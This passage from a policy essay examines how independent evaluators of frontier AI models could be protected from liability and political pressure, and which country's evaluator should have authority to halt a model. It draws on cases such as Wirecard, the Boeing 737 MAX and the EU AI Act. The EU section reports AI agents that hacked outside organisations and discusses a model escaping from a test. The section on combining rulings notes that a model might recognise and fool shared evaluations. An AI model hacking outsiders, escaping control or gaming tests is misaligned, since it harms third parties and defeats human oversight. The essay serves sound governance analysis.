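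In its June 2026 plan, OpenAI rejects "blanket safe harbors" and keeps developers accountable for severe harms. This fits its view that developers, not CAISI, should decide whether to release a model. But how much this would help a victim would depend on details that, as Khan notes in a commentary on the plan, OpenAI does not give: how careful a developer must be, who could sue, and whether following the rules would be a complete defence or only evidence of care.

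A presumption seems a reasonable compromise if it is narrow. A clearance on cyber ability should not create a presumption that the developer protected its model from theft. The presumption should end if the developer materially changed the model, ignored a later warning or hid evidence from the evaluator. The law would have to state the last exception explicitly, because in *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001) the Supreme Court held that patients could not use state law to sue a company for deceiving the FDA.

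### Comparing the remedies

There are several ways to stop liability from ruining evaluators or distorting their rulings, and lawmakers could combine them.

| Remedy | Main benefit | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cap on damages | An evaluator can estimate its worst loss and insure against it | Victims of a large disaster recover little from the evaluator |
| Immunity for good-faith rulings | Neither side can use a lawsuit to influence an honest ruling | The evaluator has less reason to be careful |
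| Insurance | There is money for victims, and insurers have a reason to check the evaluator's methods | Rare disasters are hard to price, and insurers may exclude them |
| Indemnity | The developer or the government pays claims against the evaluator | A developer's promise is worthless if it goes bankrupt |
| A duty that stays with the developer | Victims can sue the company that built the model and profits from it | The largest disasters could cost more than any company can pay |

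The *Sundancer* case shows how immunity can work for a private body. The American Bureau of Shipping had issued the ship's safety certificates on behalf of the Bahamas, where the owners had registered it, and Bahamian law protected anyone doing such work in good faith from liability. The Bureau had no such protection for a separate certificate that the owners needed for insurance. An American law could protect verifiers when they make rulings that the state requires, but not when they sell a developer other services.

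The case against immunity is strongest when an evaluator misses a crossing. The threat of a lawsuit from victims is one of the few financial pressures that offset a private evaluator's wish for repeat business, and full immunity would remove it. Immunity limited to the developer's claims over a false halt would leave that threat in place and make evaluators less afraid to rule against a client.

Brundage and colleagues suggest "targeted safe harbors" for auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practices, designed so that victims would still have someone to sue. An evaluator would not have to guarantee that its ruling was right, but it would lose its protection if it skipped a required test or ignored a warning sign comparable to the missing gel in the PIP case. However, AI evaluation has few established practices for a court to apply. Written criteria agreed before the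 test would help honest evaluators show that they had done what they promised.

A developer that indemnifies an evaluator should not be able to cancel the indemnity after an unwelcome ruling, because that would make the evaluator even more dependent on the developer. The indemnity should cover claims from victims but not the evaluator's own fraud. A government indemnity is more reliable, but it makes taxpayers bear a risk that the developer created.

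Keeping the main duty with the developer is probably the most important of the five. The developer controls the model, earns the money from it and can keep looking for problems after the evaluator leaves. If a clearance doesn't end the developer's liability, the developer has a reason to tell the evaluator about anything worrying. The evaluator could then have a modest, capped liability for serious carelessness, backed by compulsory insurance. Developers would complain that they had to obey the evaluator and still pay when it was wrong. A narrow presumption of care, or protection from punitive damages, would partly answer that complaint.

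Nuclear power offers a model for disasters too large for one company to pay for. Most countries with nuclear plants make the operator liable for an accident, even if a supplier or contractor caused it. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act requires plant operators to buy insurance and to contribute to a shared pool after a major accident. Together, these provide around $16 billion. The Act limits the industry's liability to that amount and leaves Congress to decide what to do about any damage beyond it. A similar pool for AI would give every developer a financial interest in its rivals' safety, although a handful of companies would have to fund it.

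None of this compensates a developer for an honest but mistaken halt. A government could agree to pay part of the loss, which might make developers less hostile to outside rulings and would be fairer to a small company that could not survive the delay. But the payment would appear in the government's budget soon after the mistake, while the cost of failing to detect a crossing might never appear there, so officials would have their own financial reason to clear doubtful models.

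## Whether a government evaluator can halt a national champion

If a government institute halted a leading AI company, it would harm the government it works for, and compensation would be a small part of that harm. Such a company pays taxes, supports the stock market and may supply the armed forces, and politicians point to it as proof that their country is ahead. In September 2026 OpenAI was reportedly seeking new money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and Basu writes that President Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy.

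The commercial costs of a halt can appear within days. After the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two models offline in June 2026, a Chinese AI lab's share price roughly doubled, according to a letter from five senators published by Senator Schiff's office (2026). The letter doesn't show that the shutdown caused the rise, but the senators worried that customers would switch to Chinese models if American ones could disappear without notice. A halt over a capability threshold could last much longer than that eighteen-day interruption.

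An evaluator can give way to this pressure even if nobody orders it to. Its staff may already believe that the company is too valuable, or too well run, to be a serious danger. Laws that protect an evaluator's independence work mainly against orders and do much less about shared assumptions.

### What has happened to the institutes since 2025

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on crime and national security, not bias or free speech. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the American institute CAISI, promising that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". He also gave it the job of guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, so it has to defend the companies whose models it tests for danger.

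Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI kept evaluating models under its new mission, although observers had expected it to switch to speeding up AI. By November 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

| | United States | United Kingdom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parent body | A standards agency within the Commerce Department | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
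| Head | No permanent one since July 2026 | Two directors |
| Yearly budget | $10 million, or about $15 million counting part of a loan | Roughly $80 million to $90 million |
| Latest funding news | A House bill would allow up to $20 million | An extra £120 million, announced in October 2026 |
| Public reports on models | Largely stopped in June 2026 | Continuing |

The American centre has had trouble keeping a leader. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, headed it for four days in April 2026. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House removed him, partly because it disliked Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of the parent agency has since run the centre as acting director.

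In June, administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government put Trump's new executive order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* attributes this to a *Wall Street Journal* story based on unnamed sources. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, responded to the report with a letter asking the White House to let the centre publish again (Senator Budd's office, 2026). The pause was not total. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman writing to Lutnick in August, cites a July assessment by CAISI and UK AISI of Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks. But in November, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research.

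The press has documented an order for CAISI to keep quiet, but there is no public evidence that an official has changed a finding or dictated a conclusion about a model at either CAISI or UK AISI. Keeping the centre quiet is less serious than falsifying a result, but it has a similar effect on outsiders, who can't tell whether the centre has found anything alarming. The order doesn't seem to have been designed only to protect American companies, since Khanna's main complaint was that the centre had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

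Two former officials also told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Some critics fear the centre will soften its findings as a result. Other people hope the arrangement will bring the centre more attention and money, both of which it could use.

So far the government has mostly ignored CAISI rather than pressured it. The centre seems to have tested one of Anthropic's models days before the June suspension, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities. But Transformer describes the decision as the result of a "war of influence" among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, in which CAISI's tests mattered little. The government has no need to suppress CAISI's findings while it can disregard them. If Congress made the centre's rulings binding, its staff would probably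 face much stronger pressure, so their experience so far is a poor guide to how they would cope.

Outsiders also can't check what the government has promised to do with test results. The White House finished its voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A non-profit sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the administration. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House then declined to hand over the key ones.

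Trump has put AI policy under a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, according to Stan. In a statement about the task force to the Associated Press, the White House said Trump had commissioned a report on the risks and would ensure "continued U.S. leadership". An intelligence chief has equally good reasons to worry about dangerous models and to want American models to stay ahead of China's.

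UK AISI has been more stable and has more influence within its government. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, also advised the prime minister on AI, and in September she became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Her roles help the institute get the government's attention. But because she helps shape the government's AI policy while holding a senior post at the body that tests models, she might find it awkward to publish a finding that embarrassed the government.

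The institute has published unwelcome findings, including some about OpenAI's Astra, but mostly about American companies. Britain has no AI company as important to it as OpenAI is to the United States. The nearest is Google DeepMind, which is based in London but belongs to an American company. UK AISI's candour about foreign models is therefore only weak evidence of what it would do about a British one. It is more exposed to pressure from the developers themselves, because it can't compel them to share their models and relies on their goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*).

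### BaFin and Wirecard

Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, had far more legal power than either institute when it dealt with Wirecard, a payments company based near Munich. In September 2018 Wirecard replaced Commerzbank in the DAX, the index of Germany's 30 leading listed companies. At Wirecard's peak, investors valued it at about €24 billion. Germany had few technology companies of that size, and many politicians were proud of Wirecard.

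On 30 January 2019 the *Financial Times* reported that a Wirecard executive in Singapore was suspected of using forged and backdated contracts. The shares fell sharply. On 18 February BaFin banned investors from placing new bets that Wirecard's share price would fall, known as short positions. The ban lasted two months, and BaFin had never before imposed one to protect a single company. It said that Wirecard was important to the economy and that the price swings threatened confidence in the market. Munich prosecutors had also told BaFin about an alleged plot by short sellers and journalists, a story that came from Wirecard's side.

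In April BaFin filed a criminal complaint over suspected market manipulation, naming short sellers and two *Financial Times* journalists, Dan McCrum and Stefania Palma. Many investors took the ban and the complaint as signs that the regulator believed the company.

BaFin asked for a check of Wirecard's accounts. German rules at the time required a private panel with few staff to carry it out first, and the panel had not finished when the company collapsed. BaFin supervised Wirecard's banking subsidiary directly, but most of the business fell outside its normal banking supervision because it classed the group as a technology company.

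The newspaper kept publishing, and in October 2019 Wirecard hired the accounting firm KPMG to clear its name. The following April, KPMG said it could not verify most of the profits it had examined. On 18 June 2020 Wirecard's regular auditor, EY, refused to approve the accounts because €1.9 billion was missing. The money had probably never existed. Wirecard filed for insolvency a week later, the first DAX company to do so. Prosecutors dropped their investigation of the journalists that September.

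The German government replaced BaFin's president in 2021. A new law let BaFin investigate company accounts itself and gave it stronger search powers. The law also barred BaFin employees from trading in the shares of companies the agency supervises, after it emerged that some of them had traded in Wirecard. Even after these reforms, BaFin remained under the supervision of the finance ministry.

A parliamentary inquiry questioned Finance Minister Olaf Scholz and Chancellor Angela Merkel, who had spoken up for Wirecard on a trip to China in September 2019. It found no order from ministers to protect the company, though they had a channel for giving one. BaFin reported to the ministry often and in detail, sometimes before it acted, and in November 2020 the European Union's markets regulator, ESMA, found that this heightened the risk of political influence.

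Shared assumptions explain more of what went wrong. BaFin seems to have found it easier to believe that foreign speculators were attacking a successful German company than that a member of the DAX had invented its profits. It relied on accounts that a large auditor had approved for years. ESMA had also endorsed the short-selling ban, so the mistake wasn't confined to people who wanted a German champion. BaFin could have made the same errors even if it had been free from any minister's control.

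An AI evaluator might make a similar mistake if its staff saw their own country's developers as careful and foreign developers as the threat. American politicians encourage CAISI to look abroad. According to Senator Budd's office, his letter praises CAISI for publicly comparing Chinese models with American ones and for exposing security flaws. That work is useful, but it doesn't show whether an American model has crossed a threshold.

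### A regulator that stopped a state-owned company

Regulators sometimes act against companies their governments favour. In 2017 the French state owned more than 80% of EDF, which ran all of the country's nuclear power stations. That September the nuclear safety authority, ASN, ordered EDF to temporarily shut down all four reactors at its Tricastin plant. Part of a canal embankment beside the plant might have failed in a very strong earthquake and flooded the site, which could have led to a meltdown. EDF said publicly that it didn't need to stop the reactors while it strengthened the embankment, but it had to obey. It began restarting them in December, after the work.

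ASN could act because EDF couldn't show that the embankment would hold, without having to prove that it would fail. This is very close to a rule-out standard. ASN also had good legal protection. Five commissioners ran it, each with a single six-year term, and the government could remove them only in narrow circumstances.

Halting some of EDF's reactors was still easier than halting a leading AI company would be. EDF had 58 reactors and kept most of the others running, and no foreign rival could take its customers in the meantime. The closest equivalent in AI would be holding back one model while its developer kept selling its others. The United States is a less encouraging example, since its aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX later than most others did.

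The suspension of Anthropic's models doesn't belong on this list, because the company was already out of favour with the White House. In ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), Anthropic supports the government's right to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process, but says this order "does not adhere to those principles". So an evaluator needs protection from political pressure both to clear companies the government likes and to halt those it dislikes.

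### Which protections would help

The AI Security and Innovation Act, a House bill, would make CAISI harder to abolish by writing it into law. The bill would also order a study of moving the centre out of its parent agency. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have discussed putting it in another department because the Commerce Department's main job is to promote economic growth. But neither legal status nor a move would stop a president from choosing a compliant director.

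A fixed term would stop a government from quietly declining to renew a director who had annoyed it, especially if nobody could serve twice. It would do little to prevent dismissal. In August 2025 President Trump fired the commissioner of labour statistics, who was in the second year of a four-year term, hours after her agency published weak employment figures. A government can also leave the post empty and rely on an acting head, who has no fixed term. A director who can't be reappointed will also eventually need another job, perhaps at an AI company.

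The obvious way to protect a director from dismissal is to let the government remove them only for cause, such as misconduct or neglect of duty. In the United States this may be unconstitutional. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court allowed Congress to give this protection to members of the Federal Trade Commission. But in *Seila Law* (2020), it held that Congress could not give it to the single director of a powerful consumer finance agency. In 2025 the Court let Trump remove members of several commissions while they challenged their dismissals, and in December of that year it heard *Trump v. Slaughter*, which put the 1935 precedent in question. Even if the Court upheld that precedent in full, *Seila Law* would bar Congress from protecting the single director of an institute with the power to halt companies.

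The Court has been more willing to accept protection from firing for junior officials with limited duties and no power over policy. An institute that only reported test results would therefore have a better claim to that protection than one whose rulings were binding. If Congress gave CAISI's director the power to issue binding rulings, it probably could not also make the director hard to fire.

Britain has no such obstacle. The chancellor needs the consent of a parliamentary committee to dismiss the leaders of the Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the official economic forecasts. Parliament could protect the leaders of the UK AI Security Institute in the same way, but the institute is currently a directorate of a government department, so Parliament would first have to make it a separate body. Even then, ministers could cut its budget or narrow its mission.

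A levy on AI companies would protect an evaluator from annual budget fights. But BaFin also gets its money from the companies it supervises, and it still missed the fraud at Wirecard. A guaranteed income also doesn't help if the person in charge won't use it. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its budget from the Federal Reserve, and in February 2025 its acting director told the Federal Reserve that he would not take the next instalment. If each company paid a levy in proportion to its revenue, an evaluator that halted the biggest one would cut its own budget. Legislators could avoid this by fixing the total for several years and making the other companies cover any shortfall.

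Requiring the evaluator to publish its findings before officials respond would do the most to counter the kind of pressure that the press has documented at CAISI. Officials couldn't suppress or soften a result that was already public. When Trump fired the labour statistics commissioner, her agency had already released the figures on its usual timetable. The law would have to let the evaluator withhold dangerous details but require it to publish the verdict, because otherwise officials could hide the whole finding by classifying it.

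The duty has no effect if nobody starts the test. In September 2022 the British government announced £45 billion of tax cuts without a forecast from the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which had offered to produce one. Parliament has since let the OBR begin an assessment on its own initiative when a government makes changes that large. An AI evaluator would need the same right, and a right to access the model. Publication also doesn't stop a director who fears dismissal from choosing gentler tests or waiting for more evidence.

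Finally, the law could let a minister override a ruling, but only with published reasons. Germany has done this for mergers since 1973. If the competition office blocks one, the economics minister can still permit it in the public interest after hearing from an expert commission. Ministers have used the power only about ten times. In 2016 Sigmar Gabriel let the supermarket chain Edeka buy a smaller rival to save jobs. The head of the commission resigned in protest, and a court, which had Gabriel's written reasons to examine, suspended the permit because it thought he might have been biased.

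This arrangement makes secret overrides harder, but a minister who is willing to take the blame can still clear a dangerous model. It might also increase the pressure on the evaluator before it rules, because a minister who would have to defend an override publicly has good reason to ask quietly for a favorable finding. The law should therefore also require the evaluator to keep a public record of its contacts with ministers and developers while a ruling is pending.

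These protections would have done little to counter BaFin's assumptions. An evaluator also needs people who don't share its assumptions, such as a second team whose job is to argue that the model has crossed the threshold. Writing the criteria before the test would help too, because the same criteria would apply to favoured and unpopular companies.

### Elected control

Making the evaluator independent of ministers raises a democratic objection. A body that can halt a major industry affects jobs, savings and national defence, and voters should be able to change its course. If ministers can't dismiss its director, control its budget or see its findings first, they may have to answer for damage they couldn't prevent. An institute might also attract people who already think AI is dangerous, and they could be too quick to order a halt. Its independence would then make it harder for politicians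 to reverse a mistaken halt.

Defenders of independence can reply that elected officials would still control the most important choices. The legislature would decide which dangers count, how much doubt justifies a halt and how long a halt may last, and it could change these rules later. The evaluator would apply them to a particular model. Britain sets interest rates in roughly this way. The government chooses an inflation target and the Bank of England decides how to meet it. The Treasury can take over in extreme circumstances, though no government has ever used this power, and its order lapses after 28 days unless both houses of Parliament approve it.

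The reply is a stronger argument for letting an evaluator report its findings independently than for letting it halt a company. Voters gain nothing when a minister can alter a test result, and they can hold the minister to account more easily if they know what the result was. Halting a company is a larger power, and central banks had long experience before governments trusted them to set interest rates. CAISI has had three names in three years and has no permanent head. Congress could reasonably let it publish freely now, keep its rulings subject to public override, and see how it performs before making those rulings final.

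## Which country's evaluator decides

A US president could pressure CAISI to clear an American model, but could not pressure the European Commission in the same way. Foreign evaluators could therefore act as a check on a government that favours its own companies, but only if they have some authority over those companies.

### Four grounds for authority

Suppose a company incorporated in the United States trains a model in a data centre in the United Arab Emirates, keeps a copy of the weights on servers in Japan and wants to sell access in Germany. Four governments have some hold over it:

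| Ground | Country in the example | What its government could do | What would remain out of reach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where the company is incorporated | United States | Order the company to stop work anywhere and punish executives who refuse | The foreign data centres, without local help |
| Where it trains the model | United Arab Emirates | Shut down the training computers | Copies that the company has already moved |
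| Where it holds the weights | Japan | Seize or lock the servers | Every other copy |
| Where it sells the model | Germany, through the EU | Block sales and fine the company | Training, internal use and sales elsewhere |

The EU could keep the model from German customers but could not switch off the computers in the Emirates. The company could still finish training the model, use it for its own research and sell it elsewhere. A sales ban does almost nothing about a model that has crossed a threshold for automating AI research, because that model is most useful to the company that built it. A ban also gives Germany limited protection from cyberattacks, since a criminal with access to the American version could still attack a German hospital.

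The government of the country where a developer is incorporated has the most power over training, because it has legal authority over the people who run the company. Most leading developers are American or Chinese, so letting the country of incorporation decide would leave nearly every important ruling to two governments.

### The EU's powers

The European Union has unusually strong legal powers over foreign developers. *Article 2* of the EU AI Act applies the law to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The European Commission's AI Office began enforcing the rules for these models on 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

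*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers of increasing severity. The office can demand documents, evaluate the model itself or through independent experts, and tell the developer to reduce a risk or take the model off the market. The European Commission's *Article 93* calls this last power a "request", but a company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

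The access rules are also strong. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission ask for a model's weights and for everything the developer's own employees can see. The Commission can make the developer switch off logging so the company can't watch the tests. It can also keep a model off the market before completing an investigation, in urgent cases where there is a risk of serious damage.

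An urgent ban requires an initial finding that the developer has broken the Act, so a dangerous capability is not enough. A developer whose model had crossed a threshold could argue that it had followed all the rules. The Commission could reply that the Act also requires developers to reduce large-scale risks, and that this developer had not done enough. The dispute would then concern safeguards as much as the threshold.

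A bigger limitation is that the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. That exclusion is already in dispute. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

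*EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes a Commission official as saying, "We won't enforce in the testing phase". The official argued, however, that the EU AI Act applies if a model escapes and affects the EU market, which the Commission compares to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, said it was "a bit of a stretch" to claim that a company had put an agent into service when the agent had escaped from a test. Even under the Commission's reading, the AI Office could act only after an escape, which is too late for a pause meant to prevent one.

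There is also an argument that a company puts a model into service when its own staff start using it in the EU. If courts accepted this, the AI Office could reach some models before their release, but a developer could respond by keeping its internal work outside Europe.

The AI Office has started quickly. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that it sent its first formal information requests on 24 August. But Christoph describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small, and mentions a recommendation that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

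### Britain, China and the international network

UK AISI has tested more American models than most foreign evaluators have, but its access depends on companies and, as became clear in September 2026, on the US government. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the institute. In *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, Jones (2026) called this the first time the company had bypassed the institute.

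The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. An official explained, "Because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The administration said it wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. UK AISI got its access back after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri.

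The White House had a plausible security reason, and the interruption was short. But the interruption shows that a developer's home government can stop a foreign evaluator from making a ruling by keeping the model away from it. Britain could require by law that models be tested before they go on sale there, but a developer that doesn't sell in Britain could ignore that law. It would not have helped with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic initially offered only to American organisations.

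China has its own compulsory system. Since 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have generally had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator. The assessments have focused on banned political content and other unlawful output, so passing one is little evidence of whether a model has crossed a threshold for cyberattacks or automated research. In 2025 several Chinese institutions formed the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to foreign AI institutes, but it is not a regulator.

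OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in mainland China, so China has no sales to block. Western governments have no right to inspect a Chinese model in training. Many Chinese developers publish their weights, and foreign institutes can then test the models without permission, but by then nobody can recall every copy.

UK AISI lists ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES): Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The group began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and changed its name in December 2025, when the UK became its coordinator, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025).

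Members of the NAAIMES network have run joint tests to learn how to evaluate models consistently. The third exercise covered AI agents, and UK AISI lists representatives of every member except the United States for that exercise. In July 2026 the network published a guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026). The network can't order a developer to share a model or a member to accept another member's result, and its members have different aims. CAISI intends to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions, according to NIST (2026), the standards agency it belongs to.

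### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators have divided this kind of authority since the 1940s. The country where a manufacturer designs an aircraft normally certifies it. Other countries usually accept that certificate after limited checks, but each can keep the aircraft out of its airspace. For decades, most of the world relied heavily on the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

The FAA in turn relied on Boeing. American law let the agency delegate certification work to the manufacturer's employees, and by late 2016 Boeing could approve 79 of the 91 certification plans for the new 737 MAX. The aircraft's MCAS software pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. It used one sensor at a time, so a single false reading could trigger it repeatedly. Boeing made the software more powerful late in development without giving the FAA a complete, updated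 safety assessment.

In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. That December, FAA analysts estimated that the fault could cause as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if it wasn't fixed. The agency let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and another MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019.

| Date (2019) | What happened |
| --- | --- |
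| 10 March | Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashes, killing 157 people |
| 11 March | China grounds the MAX first, and Indonesia follows; the FAA tells other regulators that the plane is airworthy |
| 12 March | Singapore, Australia, Malaysia, Britain and the European Union act; the FAA says it has no basis for a grounding |
| 13 March | New Zealand, the United Arab Emirates, Vietnam and others follow, then Canada, and a few hours later the United States |

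The Washington Post's *China taking lead to ground Boeing 737 MAX 8* presents China's early decision as a challenge to American authority over civil aviation. Fortune (2019) pointed out that the groundings by Britain and Australia mattered more to the FAA's standing, because both were close allies that had usually followed it. Aviation Today (2019) described the United States as the last place where the MAX was still flying.

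The FAA said that new evidence from the wreckage had changed its mind, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019). Canada also cited new data, although its transport minister had earlier said he would happily fly on the plane (Travelweek, *Boeing and the worldwide grounding of the 737 Max*). The new evidence may have been decisive, but most of the regulators that grounded the plane earlier acted without it, and knew less about the aircraft than the FAA did. They thought two similar crashes were reason enough to ground it until someone showed that it was safe, whereas the FAA first wanted proof that the crashes were linked. So the disagreement was partly about the standard of proof, and the countries that applied something like a rule-out standard were right.

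The FAA cleared a modified Boeing 737 MAX in November 2020, but other regulators no longer relied on its judgment. The European regulator reviewed the changes itself, conducted its own test flights and allowed the plane back into service in January 2021. Canada also approved it that month, with extra requirements for pilots. China waited until December 2021 to approve it, and Chinese airlines did not resume MAX passenger flights until January 2023. China may have been more careful, but its trade dispute with the United States makes the delay hard to interpret. If a country's evaluator ruled that a foreign rival's AI had crossed a pause threshold, the ruling would raise the same suspicion that national interests had influenced it.

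Many regulators seemed to agree on the original certificate, but most of them were relying on one regulator, which was relying on the manufacturer. If five institutes cleared an AI model but four of them had only read the first one's report, their clearances would have the same problem.

Boeing kept building the MAX after regulators worldwide grounded it, and stopped only in January 2020, when it had about 400 planes it couldn't deliver. Being unable to sell its product puts less pressure on an AI developer, because it can use an unsold model to do its own research. Aviation regulators also had two crashes to react to, while an AI threshold is supposed to trigger a halt before anything comparable happens.

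### Home and host supervisors in banking

Banking regulators have the same problem when a bank operates abroad. The supervisor in the bank's home country oversees the whole group, while the supervisor in a host country oversees the bank's business there and can refuse the bank entry if it thinks the home supervisor is too weak.

International regulators strengthened these rules after the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) collapsed in 1991. BCCI had its holding company in Luxembourg and its main subsidiaries in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, but managed much of its business from London and operated in about 70 countries. No supervisor could see all of the group, which helped it hide an enormous fraud. An AI company could similarly have its parent company in one country, do its training in another and keep its most worrying internal model in a third.

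Host countries now often require a foreign bank to set up a local subsidiary with its own capital. A country could likewise require a developer to run its model through a local company on local servers. That would help the country enforce a sales ban, but it still couldn't see or stop the training of a more capable model abroad.

### Combining three rulings

Suppose three countries' evaluators test the same model. Each wrongly halts a model that is below the threshold 10% of the time and misses a crossing 20% of the time. If their errors are independent and any one of them can order a halt, the result is:

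- False halts: 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%, because the model goes ahead only if all three clear it.
- Missed crossings: 0.2³ = 0.8%, because all three have to miss it.

If a halt needs two votes out of three, the figures are:

- False halts: (3 × 0.1² × 0.9) + 0.1³ = 2.8%.
- Missed crossings: (3 × 0.2² × 0.8) + 0.2³ = 10.4%.

A majority rule produces fewer missed crossings and fewer false halts than a single evaluator would. Letting any one evaluator order a halt makes missed crossings very rare but nearly triples the false halts. The better rule depends on how common crossings are and how much worse it is to miss one than to halt falsely. If 5% of the models tested have crossed the threshold, letting any one evaluator order a halt is better than majority rule only when a missed crossing is more than about 48 times as bad as a false halt. If 20% have crossed, the figure drops to about 10.

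These results depend heavily on independence. The last two columns below assume that in half of all cases the three evaluators effectively run the same test and get the same answer:

| Rule | False halts, independent | Missed crossings, independent | False halts, half shared | Missed crossings, half shared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One evaluator alone | 10% | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Any of the three can halt | 27.1% | 0.8% | 18.6% | 10.4% |
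| Two of the three must agree | 2.8% | 10.4% | 6.4% | 15.2% |
| All three must agree | 0.1% | 48.8% | 5.1% | 34.4% |

With half the cases shared, missed crossings under the any-one rule become 13 times as common. Shared tests have this effect because a flaw in one misleads everyone who uses it. If a task is broken or the elicitation is poor, three teams will record the same false failure, and a model that has learned to recognise the test may fool all three. Several national institutes, including the American one, already use UK AISI's evaluation software, Inspect, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. Using the same software doesn't force them to use the same tasks, but it makes tasks easier to share and can spread a bug.

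Sharing tests also has advantages. It saves work for evaluators, a very small profession, and stops a developer from dismissing a bad result because another country used an easier test. A sensible compromise would be for all teams to run a common core of tests, and for each team to add private tasks and do its own elicitation.

The any-one figures apply only if a halt in one country is binding everywhere. If each evaluator controls only its own market, a model that has crossed the threshold reaches at least one of the three markets whenever any evaluator misses the crossing. This happens 48.8% of the time if their errors are independent. Separate national rulings therefore protect people from a danger that spreads across borders about as badly as a rule requiring all three evaluators to agree on a halt.

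### Four ways to divide the authority

| Option | Main advantage | Main weakness | Incentive to relocate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The home country decides | It can stop training | Other countries depend on a government that may favour the company | Strong: move the company to a lenient country |
| Any major market may halt | Other countries don't have to trust the home evaluator | More false halts, and a risk of trade disputes | Weak: moving doesn't help if the company still wants to sell there |
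| Mutual recognition | One review is enough | Every member inherits one evaluator's mistake | Strong: move to the most lenient member |
| A joint panel decides | It pools expertise and dilutes national bias | It needs a treaty and could be slow or deadlocked | Moderate: move outside the countries that joined |

Leaving the decision to the home country has a great practical advantage, because its government can enforce a halt during training. Relocating to avoid a halt is also hard, since a frontier developer needs scarce chips, a huge supply of electricity and staff who may not want to move. But a company with data centres in several countries could start its next training run in the most lenient one without relocating, so the home country's rules would have to apply to the company's training abroad. The more serious problem is that the home government may have the most to lose from a halt.

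Giving every major market a veto avoids that dependence. The EU is large enough that a developer might change a model worldwide to keep selling there. The law firm Slaughter and May discusses this influence, often called the "Brussels effect", in connection with the AI Act. A developer could instead skip the strict market or release there last. If each veto applied worldwide, an evaluator with a grudge or a domestic rival to protect could stop a foreign company, and few home governments would agree to that.

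Mutual recognition, in which countries accept one another's evaluations, would suit developers and save evaluators a lot of work, but a company that could qualify for review in several countries would choose the easiest. The common standards of evidence that Anthropic wants would help, but they can't guarantee that evaluators put in equal effort, and one underfunded institute could weaken the whole system. Participating countries would need the right to repeat a test and to stop recognising an evaluator that kept missing problems.

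In the example, a joint panel has the best error rates if it decides by majority and its members test separately. It is also the option furthest from existing. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would create a similar panel, and Brussels was looking at a global AI deal after the US midterms, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. An agreement without the United States and China would cover few of the leading developers.

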